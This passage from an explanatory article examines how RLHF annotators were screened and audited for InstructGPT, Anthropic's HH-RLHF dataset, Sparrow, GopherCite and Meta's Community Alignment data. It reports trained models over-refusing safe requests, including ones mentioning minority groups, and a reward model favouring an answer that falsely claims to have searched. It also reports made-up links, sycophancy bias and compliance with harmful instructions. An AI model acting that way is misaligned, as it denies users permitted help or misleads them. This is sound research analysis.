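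Some papers support longer tests. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends checking preference annotators with between a few tens and a hundred questions with known answers. An older paper on crowd workers, *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014), recommends calculating a margin of error before dismissing anyone. If a worker gets a third of the questions wrong, the estimated error rate is the same whether they answered a few questions or many, but it is much less reliable after a few. Employers who fire good workers by mistake may also get a bad reputation and find it harder to recruit. The margin of error matters in hiring too, since a candidate who scores 38 out of 50 could plausibly have a true agreement rate from about 63% to 86%.

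### Whether the researchers would pass

The 75% cutoff may be higher than the rate at which the researchers agree with one another. In OpenAI's summarization project, researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. Someone with a true agreement rate of 73% would pass a 50-item test about 38% of the time and a 200-item test about 29% of the time. The longer test is harder for this person to pass because it measures agreement more precisely, and their true rate is just below the cutoff.

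The figure comes from summaries, and OpenAI did not publish how often researchers agreed on the InstructGPT test. They may have agreed more often than on summaries, or chosen clearer items than the annotators would later see. Removing items on which researchers disagree makes the test fairer, since a candidate's answer shows little about the candidate when the researchers themselves are evenly split. But the test then leaves out hard cases that the hired annotators will meet, so a high score is weaker evidence of how they will handle those cases.

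### The annotators OpenAI did not screen

OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same two sources without giving them the screening test. These "held-out" annotators produced no training data. The researchers wanted to know whether people who had not shaped the model also liked its answers.

The held-out annotators, who skipped the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the screened team. The gap of 4.7 points is too large to be due to chance. This comparison doesn't show that screening raised agreement, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) might give that impression because it discusses the 72.6% as the agreement that annotators reached after screening.

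If every comparison had one right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, 77.3% agreement would mean that each held-out annotator was right about 87% of the time, and 72.6% would mean that each screened annotator was right about 84% of the time. On those assumptions, OpenAI would have done slightly better without the screening.

But people can agree because they overlook the same things. Suppose that on 7% of comparisons, roughly the share of prompts marked as sensitive, the more attractive answer contains a subtle harm. Unscreened annotators all miss the harm and choose that answer, so they always agree. Each screened annotator has a 50% chance of noticing it, so two of them agree only half the time. This alone would make the screened team's agreement 3.5 points lower, most of the gap that OpenAI found, even though its labels are better. The example is extreme, but it shows that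 a team chosen for its sensitivity could easily agree less.

The two groups may also have judged different material. Most training comparisons were between answers from similar models, while an evaluation can compare an InstructGPT answer with one from plain GPT-3, and the difference in quality is often obvious. The instructions also differed between training and evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues do not say which comparisons produced the two agreement rates.

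The agreement rates are therefore not evidence for or against the test. The researchers had selected people for agreeing with them and for handling sensitive text, but they did not publish how often either group agreed with researchers during the real work. To find out whether the test worked, they could have given both groups the same items, including many sensitive ones, and compared their answers with a carefully discussed set of answers. Hiring a few candidates who had failed the test would have been even more informative.

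### Whether the results depend on who was hired

Ouyang and colleagues reported that held-out annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did. The training annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3), and 71% (±4) when the researchers gave GPT-3 some examples to help it follow instructions. The result addresses a weakness of the summarization project, where the people who judged the finished models seem to have been the same people who trained them.

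The held-out result is good evidence that InstructGPT's advantage did not just reflect the training annotators' personal tastes. It also suggests that a developer who only wants to know which of two very different models people prefer may not need this kind of screening. The finding doesn't extend to sensitive requests, which made up too little of the evaluation to affect the overall preference much.

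In a second experiment, the researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four of them and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each group held out in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time (±0.4) and those of annotators in the held-out group 69.6% of the time (±0.9). The 2.8-point drop suggests that the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the groups shared.

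All five groups in this experiment came from the annotators who supplied the training data, so everyone had passed the screening test. If the test picks people with similar views, a reward model trained on some of them should predict the others well. The experiment shows that the reward model didn't depend heavily on particular members of the team, but not how well the model would predict people who had failed the test. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called for more work on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

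### Researchers as the answer key

The main objection to the test is that it selects people who think like the researchers. Both agreement criteria treat the researchers' labels as correct, so a candidate who flags a coded insult that no one at OpenAI has heard of scores lower for it. The researchers also graded the written replies. Only the fourth criterion allows for knowledge that the researchers lack, and it relies on self-reports from people who want the job.

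Ouyang and colleagues accepted much of this. They wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the annotators. They described the annotators as "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the models or be affected by them, and noted that they were mainly English speakers. They did not claim that they, their annotators or their customers were the right people to decide how a model should behave.

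Coyne takes the first of these statements as a sign that OpenAI was again using annotators to extend the researchers' own judgment. On this view, the self-assessment doesn't fit that purpose, because someone who can speak for a group the researchers know little about is useful for seeing things differently from the researchers. Coyne also thinks the flagging test doesn't fit, which is less convincing because the researchers compared the annotators' flags with their own.

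The two aims can be reconciled if the researchers themselves want the model to respect what different communities find offensive. Coyne argues that in such a case, developers should choose annotators for their ability to track the community's judgment, and that agreement with the developers does not matter in itself. OpenAI said it wanted people sensitive to different demographic groups, which fits this case. To test for that sensitivity, the researchers would have needed answers from members of those groups, at least for the items that concerned them.

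The instructions left some doubt about whose judgment annotators should apply. They told annotators to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, which Coyne thinks could mean following company policy, their own sense of these values or the community's. The version used for final evaluations was much more detailed, with examples of each quality and rules for trading one off against another. But for borderline cases it told annotators to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which depends on their own preferences. Annotators chosen for agreeing with the researchers might pick the answer the researchers would, but the wording didn't require it.

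The objection has limits because the test did not require uniform opinions; a candidate could disagree with the researchers on a quarter of the items and still pass. But it could still have rejected people with a consistent, defensible view of what counts as offensive along with careless ones, unless the researchers read the disagreements or asked candidates to explain them.

Labeling most comparisons only once also made such differences hard to see later. Ouyang and colleagues noted that collecting several labels per item would help identify where annotators disagree, and therefore where a single model is unlikely to suit all of them. They also suggested giving more weight to labels from members of a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. A developer can do this only if the team includes enough people from that group and the screening test hasn't excluded them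 for disagreeing.

### Chosen for sensitivity, told to put helpfulness first

The researchers selected annotators for their ability to recognize harmful text, but asked them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data. If a user asked for something harmful, an annotator following this rule would tend to favor the answer that best did what the user wanted, even if the annotator had done well on the flagging test. For the final evaluations, the researchers asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.

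Ouyang and colleagues gave practical reasons for this. A model trained to refuse harmful requests might also refuse innocent ones, and the right level of caution depends on the application. They left those decisions to later work. They said the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause real harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

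Early in the project, annotators recorded whether each output was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. Choosing more perceptive annotators would not have solved this problem, since the annotators couldn't see how the text would be used. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

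The annotators had few occasions to use some of the skills OpenAI had tested, such as writing tactful replies to sensitive prompts. Only 0.9% of the training prompts for which they wrote model answers were marked "sensitive", or roughly 115 of about 12,700 if that rate held across the whole set.

When the researchers told the models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. InstructGPT was also not significantly better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias. Ordinary customer requests produced too few sexual, violent or denigrating outputs for the researchers to find a significant difference between the models. The researchers did not train a comparison model on labels from unscreened annotators, so even the 25% reduction can't be attributed to the screening test.

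## Anthropic's spot checks of annotators' writing

OpenAI hired its InstructGPT annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, instead chose annotators for an early chat assistant by reading what they wrote. It did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

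Annotators held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they typed a message, compared two answers and picked one to continue with. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly (red teaming) and picked the more harmful answer. The dataset then recorded the other answer as preferred. Anthropic mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so in Coyne's terms they were supplying their own judgment rather than extending the researchers'.

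### Reading the most productive workers

Anthropic recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with a strong record. The researchers also tried the general and international pools. The data from those pools seemed considerably worse in spot checks, but the researchers did not study this systematically.

About 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers evaluated only those workers. They read the workers' conversations and judged these mainly on sophistication and variety. The better workers went on a "select" list and worked with Anthropic for the rest of the project. The researchers banned a few people whose data was very poor, and vetted workers from Upwork with a similarly light check. The select group grew to about 30, roughly half from each platform. The researchers wrote to the group daily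 in a shared chat room to announce tasks and discuss hard cases.

Bai and colleagues chose people this way partly because writing was quick and intuitive to judge. They also conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations would be better at telling which answer was helpful or harmful. And they hoped that varied data from many people would be about as useful as a smaller dataset they checked more intensively.

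The method suits a small team. A researcher might take a day or two to read ten conversations by each of the 20 workers who produced four-fifths of the data, and would not need to write an answer key. Because the conversations are real work, nobody has to be paid to take a test. If the same share held for all of the roughly 162,000 comparisons, each of the 20 workers supplied about 6,500 on average, so finding one bad worker would be very useful.

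But a person can write imaginative questions and then choose between two answers without reading them. Mechanical Turk workers had some reason to skip the reading, since Anthropic paid them by the task, while it paid Upwork workers by the hour. They produced data much faster than the Upwork workers and supplied about 80% of it.

The select list also covered the harmlessness work less fully, because Anthropic gave red-teaming tasks to a second, larger group of Mechanical Turk workers who were not on the list. A team that cares mainly about safety labels would want the list to cover harmlessness work more fully than other work.

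### Why the usual checks did not fit

Bai and colleagues found gold questions hard to apply because every annotator wrote a different conversation. The annotator also knows what they wanted from an answer, which a researcher reading the conversation later has to guess.

Anthropic tried having annotators review each other's conversations. Reviewers rated the conversation as a whole and each choice the author had made between answers. Agreement between author and reviewer was a poor guide to quality, because choosing between answers got harder as conversations became more sophisticated. People who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so a strict cutoff would have removed some of the people Anthropic most wanted to keep. Frequent changes to the models also made scores harder to compare over time.

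The researchers then considered scoring people on how well they reviewed others, as a stand-in for how well they wrote their own conversations. The reviewing scores agreed poorly with the researchers' spot checks of writing. Since reviewing consists largely of judging answers, this is evidence against the conjecture that good writers are good judges, but it is weak because the reviewing scores were also unreliable.

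### How often annotators agreed with researchers

The researchers measured agreement only afterwards. They agreed with annotators on about 63% of about 320 comparisons, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's projects. Guessing would give 50% agreement, and OpenAI's summarization annotators reached 73% across their training set.

With 320 comparisons, the margin of error is about five points either way. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model (Anthropic's "preference model") predicted annotators' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set. It is hard to say how much of the remaining 37% was bad labeling without knowing how often the researchers agreed with one another about these conversations.

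The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, even though it was trained only on annotators' labels. This can happen because scattered errors average out in training. If 63% of annotators share the researchers' preference in a certain type of comparison, a single label matches that preference 63% of the time, but a reward model trained on a thousand such labels will match it every time.

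Averaging annotators' judgments does not remove a bias they share, such as the preference for copied summaries at OpenAI. Bai and colleagues did not expect their annotators to do much fact-checking, and found that annotators often preferred answers with broken links. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer with an invented web address, a reward model that has learned the majority's preference will wrongly favor such answers every time.

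The detailed instructions had warned annotators that the model often made up websites, and told them to treat any link with great suspicion. The warning was not enough, perhaps because workers paid by the task lose money when they check links.

If independent errors had been the only problem, a good reward model should have agreed with the researchers much more often than the annotators did. The small improvement could mean that annotators shared many biases, that the researchers were inconsistent, or that the model had too few similar examples to average over. The labels clearly contained a good deal of useful information, though, because the reward model was right 86% of the time on a separate set of comparisons Anthropic wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

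The reward model's three most confident errors on that set all concerned honesty. In one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a search. In the worse one, it claims to have searched and gives a polished explanation with subtle mistakes. The reward model scored the worse answer much higher. One would expect this error if annotators didn't check facts, but the researchers pointed out that they had written the worse answer by hand and that it probably looked unlike anything in the training data.

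Annotators may also share a bias toward answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a model to grade about 18,000 of Anthropic's comparisons in which the user had made a claim. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of them and less agreeable in 24.9%. The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a correct factual claim, where agreeing is usually right, and only 3.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, so the annotators were not simply choosing flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model could learn a general link between agreement and reward from labels that were individually reasonable, and no check on annotators would catch that.

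### Audits of the harmlessness labels

Anthropic published its data as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, often called HH-RLHF. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 1,000 papers had cited the dataset by then and that developers had used it to train more than 200 models.

Chehbouni and colleagues examined what the "harmless" answers in the dataset looked like. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then took a random tenth of the 42,000 harmlessness conversations and labeled the preferred answers themselves, with one label per conversation.

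| Preferred "harmless" answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: the model complies or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

These figures mostly reflect the models that wrote the answers. When both candidates are harmful, even a perfect annotator has to prefer a harmful one. If a model gives a harmful answer two-thirds of the time, and the two candidates are independent, both will be harmful in 44% of comparisons. The same goes for the unhelpful answers. A confused reply is less harmful than burglary advice, and the annotators were right to treat it that way.

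The labels still had bad effects when Chehbouni and colleagues trained small models on them. GPT-2 Large, an old OpenAI model, refused almost no requests after training on the helpfulness data alone. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers, often in replies claiming not to understand the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the apparent caution may be confusion copied from the unhelpful answers.

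Refusals also depended on whom a request mentioned. The model refused 92% of safe requests containing the term "African American" but only 30% of those containing "young". Words for some minorities, such as "Muslim", appeared more often in the harmlessness conversations than in the helpfulness ones, while "young" appeared less often, so the model seems to have learned to associate some groups with harm. Filtering out conversations whose prompts contained such words reduced these refusals for almost every group tested. The problem came from what annotators chose to write about and would have occurred even if every label had been correct.

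Since Anthropic had not defined harm, annotators tested very different things. Some asked about violent crimes, and one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. Training gave these conversations equal weight.

### Audits of the helpfulness labels

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 choose the better answer in each pair four times. They counted a pair as decided if GPT-4 made the same choice at least three times. The table omits a few pairs with empty or identical answers.

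| Part of the dataset | GPT-4 agrees with the label | GPT-4 disagrees | Toxic or harmful | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 68% | 27% | 1% | 3% |
| Helpfulness test, earliest models | 73% | 23% | 1% | 3% |
| Helpfulness test, improved models | 64% | 30% | 1% | 4% |
| Helpfulness test, latest models | 51% | 42% | 1% | 5% |
| Harmlessness test | 35% | 21% | 39% | 5% |

The 39% for harmlessness is close to the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues found by hand. Liu and colleagues' training set had only about 76,000 pairs, less than half of the full dataset, and almost none of them were toxic. It was probably mostly helpfulness data, so its 27% disagreement is weak evidence about harmlessness labels.

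GPT-4 agreed with annotators less on helpfulness as Anthropic's models improved. Bai and colleagues saw a similar but smaller decline in how often their reward model predicted annotators' choices, from 74% for the earliest models to 70% for the improved ones and 67% for the latest. They attributed this decline to the difficulty of choosing between two good answers. A team that starts with adequate annotators may therefore need better ones, or more labels per item, as its models improve.

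GPT-4's disagreement with the annotators is not their error rate, partly because Liu and colleagues told it to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas Anthropic had asked annotators about one quality at a time. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one of the two did much worse than chance on the other, so a correct label under one question can easily look wrong under another. The wording Liu and colleagues printed also always put the annotator's preferred answer first. Language models often favor an answer because of its position, which could have raised or lowered the agreement.

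Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated which labels most worsened a reward model's performance on a small trusted set. Human annotators then rechecked 100 flagged helpfulness labels and judged 47 of them wrong. The share of wrong labels across the whole dataset is presumably lower, because the method picks out suspicious ones.

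Google researchers Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful recent audit, in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. They measured how a model's confidence in each label changed after they showed it a similar labeled example, and flagged the roughly 5% of training pairs with the most extreme results. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and judge which label, if either, was wrong. It judged 32.4% of the flagged labels wrong, compared with 14.9% of a random sample. On the test set, the figures were 31.5% and 18.4%.

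Song and colleagues repeated the test-set check with models from two other companies. Any two of the three models gave the same verdict on only 60–68% of pairs, mainly because some were stricter than others about calling a label wrong. The estimated number of errors in Anthropic's labels therefore depends on which model does the check, even among the best available.

Other estimates are higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives a model-based figure of 39%. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that the predictions of a reward model trained on the dataset contradicted 25% of its labels, and that reversing those labels improved later training on balance. The estimates range from 15% to 39% because each method defines a bad label differently. Some labels may not record a settled preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues,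 2026) makes this argument about this type of data in general.

Repairing the labels helped only slightly. Song and colleagues reversed 2,890 training labels, deleted 974 pairs and retrained a model from scratch. Accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.5% to 69.0%, based on a single run of each version. OpenAI's summarization team had also gained little from discarding weaker labels.

### What better selection could have fixed

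Better selection would probably have helped most with the dead links. Anyone can click a link and see whether it works, so the researchers could have used a few gold questions about links to find out which annotators checked, then trained or replaced the others.

Pairs of identical answers in the dataset could also have served as attention checks. Liu and colleagues found 548 such pairs in the training data, less than 1% of the total. Anthropic kept a comparison only if the annotator had expressed more than the weakest possible preference, so annotators apparently expressed a clear preference between identical texts, though the texts may have differed when annotators saw them. Counting these cases for each annotator would have taken almost no effort.

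Song and colleagues also found labels that favored a harmful instruction over a safe refusal. Some of these are probably careless mistakes, which gold questions could have caught. Others may come from the design of the two tasks, because an annotator who switches from helpfulness to red teaming and forgets to start picking the worse answer produces reversed labels.

Selection could not have produced a good answer when the model had offered two harmful ones. Annotators would have needed a way to reject both or write a better one. Anthropic later let its Upwork annotators edit an answer and recorded the edited version as better than the original, but only in the last phase of the project, which collected no harmlessness data.

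Asking annotators to pick the more harmful answer also meant that conversations tended to become more harmful with every turn, because each one continued from the answer picked. The models learned what to avoid, but their training data rarely included a thoughtful response to someone persistently asking for something harmful. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. Many of their early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and they advised others to have annotators pick the better answer.

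In early versions of the task, Anthropic asked annotators to provoke harmful behavior from the model while picking the least harmful answer. Some found this confusing, and it often led to errors in the data. Bai and colleagues thought clearer instructions would help. A team could also split the work, with one person trying to provoke the model and another choosing the better answer, but would then have to pay two people for each conversation.

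## Questions with known answers, from Sparrow to the Community Alignment dataset

Gold questions, which have known answers, did not suit Anthropic's project because annotators wrote their own conversations. In most safety labeling, researchers choose the items, so they can mix in gold questions. If an annotator scores below a threshold on them, the researchers might explain the mistakes and retrain the annotator, discard the labels from that session, or end the annotator's contract.

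### Writing the questions

A set of gold questions about harm needs clear examples of both harmful and harmless answers, because an annotator who marks everything harmless will pass a set made up of harmless answers. Answers with a misleading subject or tone are especially useful, because annotators who judge by either one will get them wrong. For example, advice on keeping pesticides away from children is harmless even though it is about poison, while a warm, well-written answer that recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine is harmful.

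Establishing the correct answers can take a lot of expert time. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety, one expert gave each gold rating and a pool of five experts then verified it.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes a cheaper way to find gold questions for preference work. A reward model estimates the probability that people will prefer one answer to the other, and researchers take the pairs for which this is furthest from 50%. Among the tenth of pairs where the model was most confident, its prediction matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets tested. That could still leave nearly one gold question in ten with a doubtful answer, so the paper suggests that experts filter the list. They would also need to watch for biases the reward model has learned, such as a preference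 for long answers.

The paper also recommends that gold questions look like the ordinary work. In an experiment with 90 annotators from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, some gold questions were normal comparisons with a clear winner. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared annotators who got every gold question right with those who missed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on the remaining items differed more when the gold questions looked normal. This makes sense, since an annotator can follow a printed instruction without being good at comparing answers.

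### Attention, understanding and judgment

An attention check tests whether the annotator is reading, usually by telling them which answer to select. A comprehension check is an easy example that anyone who has understood the instructions should get right. A judgment check uses more realistic items and compares the annotator's answers with those of the researchers. Scoring the checks separately helps researchers choose a remedy, because more training may help someone who has misunderstood a rule but probably won't help someone who isn't reading.

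*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), which proposes a standard way to document annotation projects, includes an example in which people rated tweets for offensiveness. Every batch of 40 questions had one attention check, two repeated questions to test consistency, and two tweets that the researchers had already labeled, covering both inoffensive and highly offensive content. The researchers dropped any batch with two or more wrong answers among these five, which removed 12% of the data. Excluding the checks and the dropped batches, about 31 of every 40 answers were usable.

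Under this rule, an annotator with a 95% chance of getting each check right would lose about 2% of their batches, and one with a 50% chance would lose 81%. But an annotator who marks every tweet inoffensive would be consistent on both repeated questions and right about the inoffensive tweet, so they would keep their batch if the attention check happened to ask for "inoffensive". Researchers can prevent this by having attention checks ask for an answer that a lazy annotator would rarely give.

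*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a similar problem in collecting safety ratings of AI-generated images. The researchers used five attention checks but also flagged raters who chose "Not harmful" unusually often, because such raters might pass both the attention checks and the consistency tests. Other warning signs were finishing very fast and writing few comments. The researchers then reviewed the flagged work by hand, which matters because some honest raters find few images harmful. They marked 20 raters as low quality.

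### Sparrow's tutorials and comprehension checks

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relied on comprehension checks for the annotators who worked on Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot that could search the web for evidence. The researchers wrote 23 rules for the chatbot, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. The annotators chose the best of several answers, judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and tried to provoke it into breaking one.

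In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used annotators who were UK-based native English speakers with university degrees. Each annotator first completed 5–10 tutorial tasks that the researchers had written by hand, and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each one. For the tasks of choosing answers and judging rules, the researchers then added comprehension checks with clear answers, and kept data only from people who passed at least 75% of them. The researchers couldn't do this for the provocation task, where annotators wrote their own messages, so they asked simple questions about the instructions instead.

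Even after these checks, Sparrow's annotators agreed on the best of three answers only 67% of the time, excluding ties, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44. The 67% is lower than the 73% for InstructGPT's annotators, who ranked several answers at a time. But if the 73% counts agreement on each pair of answers, guessing would have given 50%, and correcting for that gives about 0.45, almost the same as Sparrow's alpha.

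The 75% pass mark and the 67% agreement rate are compatible because they apply to different kinds of items. The researchers chose checks with clear answers, while ordinary comparisons include many close calls. If 40% of the comparisons were clear and annotators agreed on 95% of those, they would need to agree on only 48% of the rest to reach 67% overall. All of these annotators could easily pass the comprehension checks and still disagree with a colleague on just over half of the hard comparisons.

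Harm labels show the same pattern. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compared 945 pairs of labels on 225 prompts, using a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. With the scale reduced to two categories, kappa was 0.55. The researchers considered this unsurprising because they had chosen prompts that a good safety classifier had gotten wrong. A classifier trained on the combined labels still did slightly better than one trained on the original labels for the same prompts.

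Glaese and colleagues found that a more specific question could raise agreement. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make an early version of the chatbot misbehave. Two annotators independently judged each conversation against every rule, including a general rule against statements that could be considered harmful. Alpha was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.46) for whether the chatbot had broken the general rule, and 0.53 (0.47 to 0.59) for whether it had broken any of the specific harm rules.

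Specific rules should also make gold questions easier to write. Researchers can easily agree that telling someone which shares to buy breaks a rule against financial advice, but they may disagree about whether it is harmful. Some rules were still difficult, and agreement was low on microaggressions, which are subtle expressions of bias against marginalized groups. At least 19 of the 566 conversations aimed at the general rule contained a kind of harm that no specific rule covered.

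### GopherCite's super raters

A few months earlier, DeepMind had tested annotators' judgment more strictly for GopherCite, a model that answers factual questions and supports each answer with a quotation from a web page. Annotators judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, then chose the better of two answers. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) calls the people who passed the test "super raters".

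The researchers labeled 20 comparisons and gave them to 100 annotators. To pass, an annotator had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on each of the three judgments, excluding ties. Only 24 passed. Three more rounds of recruitment brought the number to 113, and these annotators produced all the training data.

With no ties, 85% means 17 out of 20. Someone whose true agreement with the researchers is 90% would pass any one of the three parts 87% of the time, and someone at 80% would pass it 41% of the time. If chance errors on the three parts were independent, the 90% annotator would pass all of them about 65% of the time and the 80% annotator about 7% of the time. The test kept out most weaker candidates but probably also turned away many good ones. Losing good candidates matters less when the researchers need to provide only 20 labels for a new round of recruitment.

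Menick and colleagues used an easier test whenever annotators began a new experiment. People answered four handwritten examples and saw the correct answer to each, with a justification. The researchers discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right. About 85% of people passed, compared with 24% on the judgment test.

The four examples could not keep out everyone who was guessing. A person with a 50% chance of getting each example right would pass 31% of the time, compared with 95% for someone with a 90% chance. If everyone belonged to one of these two groups, an overall pass rate of 85% would mean that about 15% of the people who took the check were guessing, as were about 6% of those who passed.

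For two of the three sets of test questions, Menick and colleagues recruited new annotators instead of using the super raters, and screened them with only the easier test. This kept the people who had trained the model from also judging it. They assigned six annotators to each answer instead of three because they expected to lose some data. With an 85% pass rate, about five of the six would remain on average.

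### Checking people who are supposed to disagree

When Meta collected the Community Alignment dataset in 2025, it could not test whether annotators agreed with its researchers, because the purpose was to record how preferences differ among people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told annotators to rely only on their own opinions, as they report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, who chose among four answers each time.

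Their attention tests therefore had only one relevant answer, which people with very different values should all choose. For example, when the user asked for an essay for a high school science project, one answer was an essay and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke.

Annotators completed ten training tasks, and 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more. It also sorted annotators into "queues" of 500 people who shared a country and language. A queue could begin the main work only after annotators had passed at least 85% of its attention tests.

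Meta's paper describes attention tests only in the training phase. Over ten training tasks, an annotator would see about one test. If the tests fell at random, only about 8% of people who failed half of them would fail two during training. If Meta had continued testing at the same rate, someone who failed half the tests would have failed one in about 4.7% of their tasks. They would have reached two failures after about 43 tasks on average, but the median annotator completed only 26 conversations. Each task was a conversation with two to four comparisons, so someone who did complete 43 would have supplied about 90 to 170 unreliable comparisons by then.

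The queue rule used much more data. Annotators in a full queue would take about 470 attention tests in total, enough to measure the queue's pass rate to within about three percentage points. A low score could reveal a bad translation, a confusing screen or poor recruitment in one country, but not which individuals were careless. A queue could also pass with many careless annotators. If careful annotators pass 95% of the tests and careless ones pass half, a queue with 22% careless annotators, or about 110 people, would score almost exactly 85%.

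The two-failure rule would also become unfair to careful people if testing went on long enough. Someone who passes 95% of attention tests has a 26% chance of failing at least two out of 20:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} - 20 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{19} \approx 0.26$$

At Meta's rate, 20 tests would take about 213 tasks, so this would mainly affect the most productive annotators. The risk depends heavily on how clear the questions are. If a careful person fails only 1% of them, the chance of two failures in 20 drops to about 2%. Choosing the essay over the cruise may well be that easy, but many gold questions about harm are harder.

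Testing costs money too. Meta's vendor paid annotators $28–90 an hour, and continuing to use 9.4% of tasks as tests would have raised the cost of each real label by about 10%.

In the main phase, Meta checked quality through written explanations. Annotators had to explain their choice for 28% of annotations, or about 19 of the median annotator's 67 comparisons. Auditors rated the explanations as high, medium or low quality, and Meta removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, copied and pasted them, or seemed to be using AI to write them. Meta had also audited explanations during training, when at least 85% of those in a queue had to be of medium or high quality.

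Written reasons suit a project like this because they let an annotator defend an unusual choice, and an auditor can see that the annotator read the answers even if the auditor disagrees with the choice. But someone has to read the explanations, and the training audit covered a random sample of only a little over 1,000 conversations. Meta also required the explanations in English so that the vendor's managers could check them, which may have made some careful annotators look worse than they were.

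Zhang and colleagues say they tried to improve quality mainly by giving annotators more guidance. They still removed more than 350 people, roughly a tenth of the number in the final dataset, for failing several quality or performance checks.

### How little three questions prove

A German study of hate speech shows that a short test can easily exclude a careful person. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) hired eight people through Prolific to label comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. Annotators judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The attention checks told them which answers to select.

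The researchers excluded one annotator who passed two of three checks during the qualification test, because a score of 67% was below their 80% threshold. With only three checks, an annotator needed a perfect score to pass.

An annotator who passes 95% of checks will fail at least one out of three 14% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$. If all eight recruits had passed at that rate and each had taken three checks, the chance of excluding at least one of them would have been 71%. The six people the researchers kept scored between 83% and 100% on attention checks in the various phases. A score of 83% means failing about one check in six, so one of the people who stayed may have failed checks as often as the person who left.

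Failing one of three checks is weak evidence of carelessness. A careful annotator who passes 95% of checks fails exactly one of three 14% of the time, and a careless one who passes half of them does so 38% of the time. If a tenth of recruits are careless and the rest are careful, a person who fails exactly one of three checks has a 24% chance of being careless. The researchers could have given this person ten more checks before deciding.

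*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, used a more forgiving rule. It included three attention checks in every 30 posts and excluded a person's annotations only after two failures. The table shows how often each of several possible rules would remove a careful annotator, who passes 95% of checks, and a careless one, who passes half.

| Number of checks | Failures that lead to removal | Careful annotator removed | Careless annotator removed |
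|---|---|---|---|
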